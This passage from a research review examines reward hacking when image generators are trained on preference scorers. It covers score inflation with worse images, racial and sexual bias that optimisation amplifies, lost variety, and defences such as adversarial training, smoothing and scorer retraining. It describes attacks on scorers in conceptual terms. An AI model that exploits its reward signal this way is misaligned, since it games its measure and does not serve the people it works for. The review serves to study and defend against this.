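If q = −0.2, s = 0.5, p = 0.7 and h = 0, the training score rises by 1.0 and the held-out score by 0.3, even though the images get worse. Comparing the two scores reveals only the part of the gain that comes from p. If h is negative, the held-out score can also fall while the images improve.

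The reward models used in much of this work are likely to share errors. Two of the three settings in the cross-reward test use HPSv2 and PickScore to check each other, although both start from the same version of CLIP. ImageReward has a different backbone, but it can still share human biases with them, such as a preference for attractive faces.

Scores from reward models with the same backbone don't always rise together, however. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2, PickScore didn't rise consistently, so it was a more useful check than its shared backbone suggests. The aesthetic predictor's score did rise, probably because it and HPSv2 both reward vivid colour.

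Choosing the most accurate held-out scorer does not solve the problem either. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for 400 steps on CLIP similarity alone. CLIP similarity rose by 7.3%. Of two held-out preference scores, ICT rose by 6.2% and HP fell by 4.4%, although the two predict human choices almost equally well (87.6% and 88.5% accuracy). ICT mainly reflects how well the image matches its prompt, and HP how much people like it. Both scores may be right, since the images could match their prompts better and look worse. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants, so averaging the two scores cannot settle it.

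In the ImageReward experiment, the held-out aesthetic score was a poor predictor of which models people preferred. The policy-gradient model ranked first on both the score and the human ratings, but RAFT ranked second on the score and last with the raters, while DRaFT ranked last on the score and third with the raters. The rank correlation over all five methods is 0.1. Five methods are too few for a reliable correlation, but this is one of the few experiments with both a held-out score and human ratings for the same trained models.

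AI judges such as GPT-4o don't use the shared CLIP backbone, but they have other weaknesses, including the sensitivity to drawn boxes and added text that Hwang and colleagues measured. Two of these judges also disagreed about which FLUX.2-dev run had done harm.

Human ratings are the obvious remedy, but these studies use few. Yan and colleagues report high win rates in a user study but don't say in the main text how many raters took part. The Arena team collected live public votes, but only on models trained with several rewards combined, not on the runs that optimised a preference score alone. The 400-prompt study covers finished models, so it can't show at which training step people began to like the images less.

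Finding that step would take relatively few human comparisons. If people preferred the trained model's image to the original model's only 45% of the time, a study would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Repeating that at ten points in a training run would take about 7,800 comparisons, roughly 1% of the human choices collected to build HPSv2.

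## Audits of demographic bias and lost variety

Even a large human study of image quality can miss some effects of optimising a score. Someone comparing two pictures of a doctor can say which looks better, but can't tell from those two pictures that the model now draws nearly every doctor as White. Audits look for such changes by counting who and what appears across many images.

### How optimisation changes the people in an image

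Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed audit, *Bias at the End of the Score*. They used ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise its score, on three one-step image models: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. Each run optimised PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP similarity or the LAION aesthetic score for 100 steps. As a control, they optimised a formula that depends only on how much fine detail an image contains.

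The first experiment used prompts for full-body photos of men and women, mostly with a stated race and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. Before and after optimisation, a public classifier graded each image's sexual content as neutral, low, medium or high, and the team flagged every image above neutral. Optimising PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. (The paper gives these figures as "19%" and "7%", but its formula subtracts the rate before from the rate after.) The largest rise was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α.

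Abdel Magid and colleagues give no error rates for this classifier on their images, and they acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some groups more readily than others. If its error rates stay the same before and after optimisation, then

measured rise = true rise × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the true rises were equal for women and men, the term in brackets would have to be 2.7 times as large for women to produce the whole gap. That is possible, but it is less likely given that the share of the visible person that is bare skin, excluding the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The conference abstract of *Bias at the End of the Score* also reports that darker-skinned women were especially affected, but the paper's chart of these results doesn't break them down by race.

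The second experiment used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, such as a doctor working in a hospital. The team first searched for starting noise that made the image model draw a person of a chosen race and gender from such a prompt, and then optimised the score starting from that noise. They labelled each image by comparing its CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. The table shows the percentage of images labelled White after optimisation, grouped by their label before optimisation.

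| Score optimised | Black before (461 images) | Asian before (147) | Latino before (78) | White before (1,114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 40.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.7 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Fine-detail control | 10.4 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

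The control and a run that minimised rather than maximised HPSv2 both suggest that the shift from Black to White subjects is not just the image model drifting back, under any optimisation, to the people it draws by default. Minimising HPSv2 turned only 23.6% of Black subjects White. PickScore, which sexualised images the most, turned no more Black subjects White than the control did.

The race labels have no published error rates either, and the starting counts are somewhat concerning. Equal groups would have had 450 images each, but the labeller classified 1,114 subjects as White and only 78 as Latino. Either the search for starting noise often failed, or the labeller tends to misclassify Latino and Asian subjects as White. The result for Black subjects is more secure because only 10.4% of them changed to White in the control, which includes both real changes and labelling mistakes.

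HPSv2 and the labeller both use CLIP, so optimising HPSv2 might shift the label without changing how the person looks. But ImageReward, which has a different backbone, had almost the same effect, while PickScore, which starts from the same version of CLIP as HPSv2, did not have that effect. Having people label a few hundred of the images would settle whether the depicted people's appearance changed.

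These percentages don't carry over directly to deployed systems. ReNO searches for the best starting noise separately for each picture, and a company that trains a model on several scores under a KL penalty may see smaller shifts. Some evidence suggests that training has similar effects, though. When Mannering and colleagues trained a small face generator on PickScore, its faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. They also checked the documentation of 18 open-weight models on Arena's leaderboard and found that at least 10 had gone through some form of preference training, but they didn't measure how much it changed those models' images.

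### Scorer error or rater bias

A score can favour images of White doctors because of scorer error or rater bias. In scorer error, the score doesn't match the human choices it was trained on. In rater bias, it reproduces those choices correctly, but they depend on the doctor's race, which shouldn't count. Optimising a score is reward hacking only if the true preference falls. If the raters would choose the optimised images, this isn't reward hacking by their standard, and the fault lies in using their taste as the target.

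A slight preference among raters can produce a large skew in the generated images. Suppose raters pick a White doctor over an otherwise identical Black one 55% of the time, and the scorer learns this exactly. The score difference is then log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the reference model generates the two equally often, the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a White doctor by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so 88% of the doctors are White. At β = 0.05, 98% are. The 86% figure for HPSv2 is therefore compatible with a slight rater bias that the scorer learned accurately and the optimiser amplified.

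To tell scorer error from rater bias, researchers could make pairs of images that differ only in apparent race, or only in how much clothing the subject wears, and have people from the original rater pool choose between them under the original instructions. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scorer's scores into a predicted choice rate to compare with people's choices. If the predicted rate for one image is 80%, an even split among people would mean scorer error, a rate of 80% would mean rater bias, and a rate of 60% would mean some of each. About 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from an even split. Repeating the test with a wider group of people would show whether the original raters were unusual.

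Abdel Magid and colleagues ran only the scorer's half of such a test, on existing sets of matched images that sometimes also differ in details such as earrings or background. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest even when the prompt described a dishonest person, so at least some of the bias is in the scores themselves rather than the optimiser. For the human half, they cite *From Preferences to Prejudice*, which found gender and racial preferences in the training data of HPS and PickScore. This suggests that rater bias plays a part but doesn't show how much the scorers add to it.

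The evidence is better for facial attractiveness, because Mannering and colleagues tested people as well as scorers. Participants favoured attractive faces more strongly when ranking by aesthetic preference than when ranking by image fidelity (p = 0.028). However, they rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

Rater bias can also become scorer error when the prompt changes. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO to optimise HPSv2.1 scores for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictor was correct on 81% of validation photographs, so its mistakes can't explain such a large rise. Few people who ask for an unattractive face would choose a beautiful one, even though raters may well prefer attractive faces when the prompt doesn't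 mention looks.

Collecting more choices from the same raters should reduce scorer error, but it would also make the scorer reproduce the raters' bias more precisely. Mannering and colleagues instead adjusted the scores using a linear function of predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Such a correction needs someone to decide which tastes shouldn't count, and it inherits any bias in the attractiveness predictor.

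### Where the bias could come from

Demographic bias and lost variety may come partly from the raters. Guo and colleagues report that nearly 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40. Annotators also had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the training data included only pairs on which the annotators agreed almost completely.

The LAION predictor depended on even narrower groups. Taylor and colleagues found that its photograph ratings came from members of an English-language contest site between 2002 and 2012. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated images, and 18 people rated the logos. Among the web images that the predictor scored 6.5 or higher, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. This audit covers a dataset that developers used, although mostly for fine-tuning. It can't show that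 the predictor responds to gender itself, since pictures of women may differ in style or in how professionally they were shot.

Prompts can also affect bias. PickScore learned from prompts that members of the public typed freely, and an earlier study that Abdel Magid and colleagues cite found child sexual abuse material in the resulting dataset. Some users presumably asked for sexual images and chose the most explicit result, which could explain why PickScore sexualises images for ordinary prompts, though nobody has shown this directly. The direction of a gender shift can also depend on the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues optimised HPSv2.1 for three prompts about faces, 61 of 300 subjects changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. With Abdel Magid and colleagues' occupation prompts, HPSv2 changed 16% of women to men and 13% of men to women.

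Some of the bias probably predates the preference data. Optimising for plain CLIP turned 33% of Black subjects White, about three times the control's rate. In the matched images, the scorers tended to favour women for occupations in which most US workers are women, and men for those in which most are men. A backbone could learn this association from captioned web pictures. But the backbone can't explain all of the bias, because HPSv2 and PickScore have the same backbone and had very different effects on race. Part of that difference may come from the ReNO settings, which don't guarantee that each scorer is optimised equally hard. Scoring the same matched images with each backbone before and after preference training would avoid this problem.

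### Less variety even with a perfect score

Even a score with no error or bias can narrow a model's output. As the KL penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring image, however small its lead. A preference score rates each image separately, so it doesn't reward variety, though someone who asks for four images usually wants four different ones.

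*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variety by generating 40 images for each of 40 prompts. It calculated the average distance between images for the same prompt using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. It also measured recall, which is the share of the original model's range of images that the trained model still covers, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images. Two unrelated pictures have a Vendi score of 2 if they appear equally often and 1.38 if one of them makes up 90% of the output.

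The table shows the results of group-relative training without a KL penalty.

| Image model and training score | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 0.75 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| trained on PickScore | 0.38 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| trained on HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 40.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, untrained | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| trained on PickScore | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
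| trained on HPSv2 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 33.8 |

The effective number of images roughly halved in every run. A KL penalty recovered little of this, raising the Vendi score from 36.9 to 43.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore. Losing some of this variety may do no harm, since a model's images before reward training differ partly because some are botched. None of these measures distinguishes differences in composition from differences caused by mistakes.

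Liu and colleagues propose DRIFT, a training method meant to preserve variety. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half with the most similar scores, which leaves out the extremes. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and rewards each image for differing from the rest of its group. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore, DRIFT reached a DreamSim distance of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. GARDO, one of the methods they compare it with, also takes variety into account.

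DRIFT's reward for variety uses DreamSim, however, so this measure is no longer independent. DRIFT and ordinary KL-penalised training had nearly equal recall, at 0.30 and 0.29, and their Vendi scores were 44.9 and 43.7. DRIFT also reached a much higher PickScore, but that was the training score, so this doesn't show that the images were better.

### Images that are meant to look wrong

Training on preference scores can also remove kinds of images that users explicitly request. Guo and colleagues tested this with their 300 captions rewritten to specify unattractive images. They used each scorer to choose between an image made from the rewritten caption and one made from the original. They used a vision-language model, which agreed closely with human raters, to determine which image fitted the rewritten caption better.

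HPSv3 chose the correct image 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while HPSv2.1 scored 57%, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP, the backbone of ImageReward, scored 97% without any preference training, so ImageReward's failures don't come from a backbone that can't match these prompts to images. The correct image was nearly always the unattractive one, which favours a scorer that only matches words to pictures.

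Emotions gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and tested whether the scorers matched a prompt for the negative emotion to the edited image. HPSv3 was right for 19% of the angry faces, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. BLIP was right for 96%, 79% and 95%. The wrong choices are most likely scorer errors, because a rater who had asked for an angry face would seldom prefer a smiling one.

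Real photographs and paintings can also score poorly. Across 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, HPSv3 scored a clean generated image an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, even though the prompt asked for the effect. The LAION predictor shows a similar bias toward realism. Taylor and colleagues found that it gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso. None of the Metropolitan Museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian works reached 6.5, though those collections contain many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor also tends to score low.

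Low scores matter most to users if they change what image models produce. Guo and colleagues compared FLUX.1-dev with a version trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity, using 30 prompts for each emotion. After this training, the average BLIP score for how well images showed the requested emotion fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger but rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happiness. Not all deployed models have this problem, as Google's closed model, Nano Banana, scored 0.84 for anger and 0.60 for happiness.

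## Experiments in training or smoothing a more robust scorer

The failures in training runs and audits start when a scorer overrates an image. One remedy is to change the scorer so that it overrates fewer images, or so that small changes to an image can't move its score far. Researchers have tried training scorers on adversarially altered images, smoothing their scores, using better data and larger backbones, and retraining the scorer while the image model learns.

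### Training on the worst nearby images

Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image x with the worst one within the perturbation budget ε:

minimise over w: average of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of loss(w; x + δ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current scorer, and the outer minimum is an ordinary training update on the attacked image. The two steps alternate throughout training. For a preference scorer, the attack would lower the score of the image that people chose and raise the score of the other one. Suppose people chose image A, which scores 1.2, over image B, which scores 0.4. The training penalty is 0.37. If the attack lowers A's score by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5, B scores 0.2 higher than A and the penalty rises to 0.80. Training can reduce that penalty by widening the score gap between A and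 B or by making the scorer less sensitive to small pixel changes.

Finding the worst change takes several gradient steps, each using about as much compute as an ordinary training step. With five attack steps per update, training takes roughly six times as much compute. The scorer may also become less accurate on clean images, because it has to rely less on features, such as fine texture, that predict people's choices but that an attacker can easily alter. Kim and Sim consider a robust preference scorer impractical for these reasons, since it would need a more expressive network and more labelled data.

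### Robust versions of CLIP

Work on CLIP gives some idea of how large these costs are. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made both of CLIP's encoders more robust. For images they used FARE, a method from 2024, which trains a new encoder g to reproduce the old encoder's output even when an attacker perturbs the image:

minimise over w: sum of [ max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of ‖g_old(x) − g_w(x + δ)‖² ]

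They tested the encoders on ImageNet, where CLIP has to pick the category name that fits a photograph. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

| CLIP version | Ordinary, clean images | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, clean images | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

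The loss on clean images was 0.4 to 4.0 points, and the largest loss may be partly due to a smaller training batch. The middle row is the most relevant here because PickScore and HPSv2 both start from a ViT-H/14 version of CLIP.

FARE also uses no labels, so making a preference scorer robust may not require more labelled data. A team could take PickScore's image encoder as g_old and train a copy whose embeddings of attacked images match g_old's embeddings of the clean ones. A scorer using the copy should give an attacked image roughly the score that PickScore gives the clean one. It would also inherit PickScore's mistakes on clean images, including any tendency to overrate saturated colours.

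Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the text encoder by changing one character of the text. When the task was to sort news stories by topic, the attack cut ordinary ViT-L/14's accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. With a robust text encoder, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 60.1%. Such an encoder could help a scorer handle typos in prompts, but it doesn't address reward hacking, because an image model in training can't edit the prompt.

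The text experiments show that a weak attack during adversarial training can be enough, and this probably carries over to images. The team's own attack tried a fixed number of random edits and took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 texts, compared with 118 seconds for the strongest alternative. After one pass through the training data, accuracy under attack was 59.8% with the fast attack and 60.2% with the slow one. Purely random edits gave about half the gain of the best setting. The scorer trained on Arena votes uses random noise and colour changes, but random noise is probably less useful for images than random edits are for text, because it seldom points in the direction that changes a score most.

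When training allowed any one-character edit, including edits that turned one English word into another, CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding edits that created new words avoided most of this loss. Similarly, training a scorer with image changes large enough to cause visible damage would teach it to disregard damage that people care about.

This problem is harder to avoid for image-quality metrics, because even slight noise can lower an image's true quality. Similarity metrics are less affected, since a barely visible change should have little effect on how similar two images look. Some similarity metrics are robust, including R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite.

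### Training on the images that optimisation finds

Small perturbations of real photographs don't cover everything that optimisation can produce. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added a second kind of training example. They start with random noise and a caption, follow CLIP's gradient for 50 steps to make the noise match the caption better, and then train CLIP to score the result below the real photograph for that caption. An energy-based model assigns low energy to likely inputs, and here the energy is the negative of CLIP's similarity score, so this training teaches the model that the optimised images are unlikely. The training also includes ordinary adversarial examples, with five attack steps each. The largest version took ten days to train on eight GPUs.

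A further experiment compared the new model, CLIP-JEM, with ordinary CLIP on an image-editing benchmark. An attack changed pixel values by at most 2/255, lowering the scores of correctly edited images and raising those of unedited images and pure noise.

| Image scored | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited to match the text | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
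| Not edited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

With ordinary CLIP, attacked noise scored as high as an unattacked, correctly edited image, but with CLIP-JEM the attack did not change the ranking of noise, unedited images and edited images. Because the two models use different scales, the attack's effect is given here relative to each model's score gap between edited and unedited images. The attack raised the unedited images' score by 2.8 times that gap for CLIP and by 0.27 times for CLIP-JEM. In a separate test, blending moderate amounts of noise into good images raised CLIP's score but lowered CLIP-JEM's.

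A more demanding test is to generate images by maximising the score directly, with no image model to keep them realistic. Ganz and Elad did this for 30,000 captions and measured FID, a distance between the generated images and real ones (lower is better). A CLIP model with only ordinary adversarial training had an FID of 82.0. The same architecture reached 26.7 when it was also trained on the products of optimisation. Resistance to small perturbations was therefore not enough to make high-scoring images look real.

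CLIP-JEM measures how well an image matches a caption, not whether people would prefer it, and its training data contain no human choices between images. The images it generates also vary little for a given prompt, so it would not solve the loss of variety seen in reward training.

### Whether a robust scorer trains a better model

A limited search found no published case of adversarially training a human-preference scorer for images and then training an image model against it. Work on text offers a close parallel. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained scorers of chatbot answers on several kinds of attack at once. The attacks included spelling changes, word swaps guided by the gradient, small changes to the network's internal word representations, and irrelevant sentences inserted into an answer.

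An attacker had up to 512 editing steps to make a bad answer outscore a good one. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 95% of cases against the ordinary scorer and 65% against the robust one. Swaps that used a language model to suggest plausible words still succeeded in 97% of cases, though they needed more steps.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot against each scorer, and an AI judge compared the answers. With the stronger KL penalty, the judge preferred the chatbot trained against the most heavily protected scorer in 45.8% of comparisons and the one trained against the ordinary scorer in 38.9%; the rest were ties. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.5% and 42.5%, and both differences were statistically significant. The chatbots trained against robust scorers also stayed closer to the original model.

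The cause of that last result is uncertain. A robust scorer may reward fewer bad answers, or it may just change the chatbot less, in which case stopping the ordinary run earlier might have worked as well. Comparing chatbots that have changed from the original by the same amount would help separate these explanations. AI judges may also share errors with the scorers, and the differences were only 4 to 7 points.

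Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one attack often failed to carry over to others. Training reward models on small changes to word representations did not reliably protect them from inserted sentences, but training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 0.03%. This is a reason to doubt that training image scorers on pixel changes of 2/255 would prevent oversaturation or duplicated limbs, which alter pixels far more.

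### Smoothing a scorer without retraining it

Randomised smoothing leaves the scorer's weights alone. It adds random noise z to several copies of an image, scores each copy, and averages the results:

r_smooth(x) = average of r(x + z), with z drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ

Averaging the score over noisy copies of an image reduces the effect of a narrow peak, because most of the copies miss it. If the original score always lies between 0 and 1, changing the image by a distance d changes this average by at most about 0.4·d/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

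The guarantee is weak for changes as large as those attackers make. In a 224-by-224 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12.2. Even with noise of σ = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, the bound on the change in score is about 19, which doesn't constrain a score that can't exceed 1. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.1, the distance would have to be below about 0.06. Smoothing may protect a scorer better than this bound suggests, but it requires many evaluations per image, and heavy noise hides fine faults that the scorer should detect.

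### Following a flattened score

Kim and Sim took the idea of smoothing as inspiration for RSA-FT, or reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Instead of averaging over nearby images, it uses the lowest score among them. The difference between an image's score and this minimum is the sharpness:

sharpness = average of [ r(x) − min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ]

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so RSA-FT takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The flattened reward is the score at that point:

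r_flat(x) = r( x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

For a small ρ, this is approximately r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, the original score minus a penalty for steepness. The penalty is larger for an image on a narrow peak than for one on a broad plateau, so training is less likely to move toward the peak.

RSA-FT makes a matching change to the image model's weights θ. It shifts them a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the score fastest, so training favours weights whose neighbours also produce high-scoring images. Each training step goes as follows:

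1. Generate an image from random noise and a prompt.
2. Compute the score's gradient with respect to the pixels, and from it the image shift δ that lowers the score.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the image model's weights, and from it the weight shift that lowers the score.
4. Generate the image again with the shifted weights, add δ, and score the result.
5. Use the gradient of this lower score to update the original, unshifted weights.

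The method doesn't change the scorer, and the extra work is mainly a second round of image generation and gradient calculation. It requires the scorer's gradient, so in this form it suits reward backpropagation but not policy-gradient training.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on the HPSv2 scorer, using prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. DRTune is a backpropagation method that computes gradients at only a tenth of the denoising steps.

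| Training method | HPSv2.1, ordinary | HPSv2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, ordinary | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp gained the most from RSA-FT. Its ImageReward, another held-out score, also rose from 0.032 to 0.528. But ordinary AlignProp had barely raised the training score above the untrained model's, while ordinary ReFL had raised it by more than 11 points. Even with RSA-FT, AlignProp stayed below ordinary ReFL on both scores in the table. RSA-FT may therefore have fixed a training run that was working badly, rather than stopped a successful optimiser from exploiting the scorer.

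In all four cases, RSA-FT raised both the training score and PickScore. There is no comparison of models at the same training score, which would show more clearly whether the flattened version relies less on HPSv2's errors. The gains were much smaller on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. Ordinary ReFL lowered its PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and RSA-FT brought it to 22.41.

Testing the two shifts separately gives mixed support for the explanation. With AlignProp, either shift alone produced most of the gain. With DRTune, the weight shift alone slightly lowered both HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The image shift is also puzzlingly small. The best setting was ρ = 0.01. Taken literally, for a 512-by-512 image with brightness from 0 to 1, this changes a typical pixel value by about 0.003/255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Replacing the score-lowering direction with a random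 one of the same length would be a simple check of whether the direction matters.

The correlations between HPSv2's sharpness and the held-out scores don't establish the cause either, because they come from checkpoints of a single training run. The held-out scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, are also related to HPSv2, since all three learned from similar kinds of human choices. A better test would take many images from one checkpoint, measure HPSv2's sharpness at each, and have people compare images with equal HPSv2 scores where the scorer is sharp at one and flat at the other.

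Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to be conclusive. They also used FID to measure how far the trained models' images had moved from the original model's. RSA-FT reduced this distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. Staying closer to the original model might therefore explain part of any benefit for ReFL, but it can't explain a benefit for DRTune.

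### Better data and larger scorers

A scorer can also improve by learning from more varied images or using a stronger backbone. Ma and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in HPSv3. The full scorer was 76.9% accurate on HPSv3's own test set. Accuracy fell to 66.6% when they kept the backbone but trained only on HPSv2's data, and to 66.3% when they kept the full data but used a smaller vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The full gain apparently required both changes, but the test pairs came from the same collection as the new training data, which favours a scorer trained on that data.

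To see whether a more accurate reward model reduced reward hacking, HPSv3's developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps with DanceGRPO, using ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3 as the reward. The model trained with HPSv2 added meaningless accessories, light effects and objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The model trained with HPSv3 did this less often, and its colours and lighting looked more natural. The developers based this comparison on their own reading of example images, without held-out scores or human ratings. The runs were also too short to show whether HPSv3 would still reduce reward hacking under longer training.

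Human comparisons support using HPSv3 to select images, a milder use than training. Ma and colleagues used each scorer to choose among four image models, then to select images over repeated rounds of partial re-noising and regeneration. People compared 100 pairs of results and preferred HPSv3's choices to ImageReward's 87% of the time. HPSv3 was therefore the better guide for selection, though some of its advantage may come from choosing a better image model. The experiment did not test what happens when training changes a model's weights for thousands of steps.

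*RewardDance* (2025) scaled scorers from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. The score is based on the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the word "yes". The method also gives the model task instructions and reference examples, and lets it reason. Larger scorers and richer context consistently improved the generated images, whether the scores were used for reinforcement learning or for selecting outputs. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, though, larger scorers only delayed over-optimisation.

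Kim and Sim say that *RewardDance* stabilises training by increasing the spread of scores. Larger differences between scores could help group-relative training if they reflect real differences in quality. But a larger spread alone is little evidence of a benefit, because doubling every score doubles the spread without changing the group-relative advantages.

### Why accuracy and robustness can come apart

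A scorer that gives every image the same score is perfectly robust but useless. A scorer can also be accurate without being robust, because a feature that hardly varies among typical images can have almost no effect on accuracy and still let an optimiser raise the score a great deal.

Suppose image quality has a standard deviation of 1. Scorer A ignores fine pixel patterns and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it orders about 85% of pairs correctly. Scorer B measures quality exactly but then adds 100 times the average of all pixel values, each multiplied by a fixed random sign, +1 or −1. For two unrelated 512-by-512 images, these averages typically differ by about 0.0003, which changes the score difference by 0.03, so B orders more than 99% of pairs correctly. An attacker who knows the signs can shift every pixel value by 8/255 in the matching direction and raise B's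 score by 3.1 standard deviations of quality.

The CLIP results show the same separation between accuracy and robustness in real networks. Accuracy on clean photographs rose from 76.4% with ViT-L/14 to 77.8% with ViT-g/14, while accuracy under attack stayed at zero. The robust ViT-H/14 was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images but far more accurate on attacked ones. In the text experiments, the most heavily protected scorer had a higher loss on held-out human preference pairs than the ordinary scorer, but training with it produced a better chatbot.

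### Retraining the scorer while the image model learns

All the scorers described so far stay fixed once image training begins. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead updated PickScore as the image model learned to exploit it. Their method, Adv-GRPO, is adversarial in the sense that the image model and the scorer compete, as in a generative adversarial network. It does not involve bounded pixel changes.

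The team trained Stable Diffusion 3 and used Qwen-Image, a newer model, to make eight reference images for each prompt. Whenever Stable Diffusion 3's images scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of possible reward hacking and fine-tuned the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher. They then continued training Stable Diffusion 3 with the revised scorer.

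Stable Diffusion 3 had an average PickScore of 21.70 before training. Flow-GRPO raised it to 22.82 and Adv-GRPO to 22.78. Twelve raters compared images for 100 prompts and preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's for quality 70% of the time. Because the two methods' PickScores are nearly equal, the raters' preference reflects something PickScore doesn't measure. The raters also judged Flow-GRPO's images to be lower in quality than the original model's, even though their PickScore was higher, which is direct evidence of reward hacking.

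On aesthetics, raters preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but Mao and colleagues report that training on PickScore with this method still tended to lower image quality.

Part of Adv-GRPO's improvement over Flow-GRPO may come from its reference images, which were generated by a newer model and which Flow-GRPO doesn't use. A related experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The team replaced PickScore with DINO, a general image-recognition network, and trained a small addition to distinguish reference images from generated ones. In more than 70% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting model to one fine-tuned directly on the reference images, for both quality and aesthetics. The same experiment with PickScore would be more informative about how to repair preference scorers.

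The references also change the goal of training, because Qwen-Image generated them and no person chose them over the images they are compared with. If the trained model starts to produce better images than Qwen-Image, the update will train the scorer to rank those images below the references. A second problem is that the update never begins if the model exploits PickScore on some prompts while its average score stays below the references' average. Human choices between new images and references would fix the first problem, and checking each prompt separately would help with the second.

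A scorer that is repeatedly updated may also stop penalising faults it learned to detect earlier. After it learns to penalise oversaturation, for example, the image model may develop another fault, and later updates may weaken the scorer's penalty for oversaturation. Keeping some of the earlier faulty images in the scorer's training data would reduce this risk. Tamber and colleagues describe a text method, Adv-RM, that instead trains a separate model to search for bad answers with high scores and adds them to the scorer's training data. An image version could collect such failures before the main training run, and people could check that the images are bad before the scorer is trained on them.

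## Experiments in combining scores and adding checks

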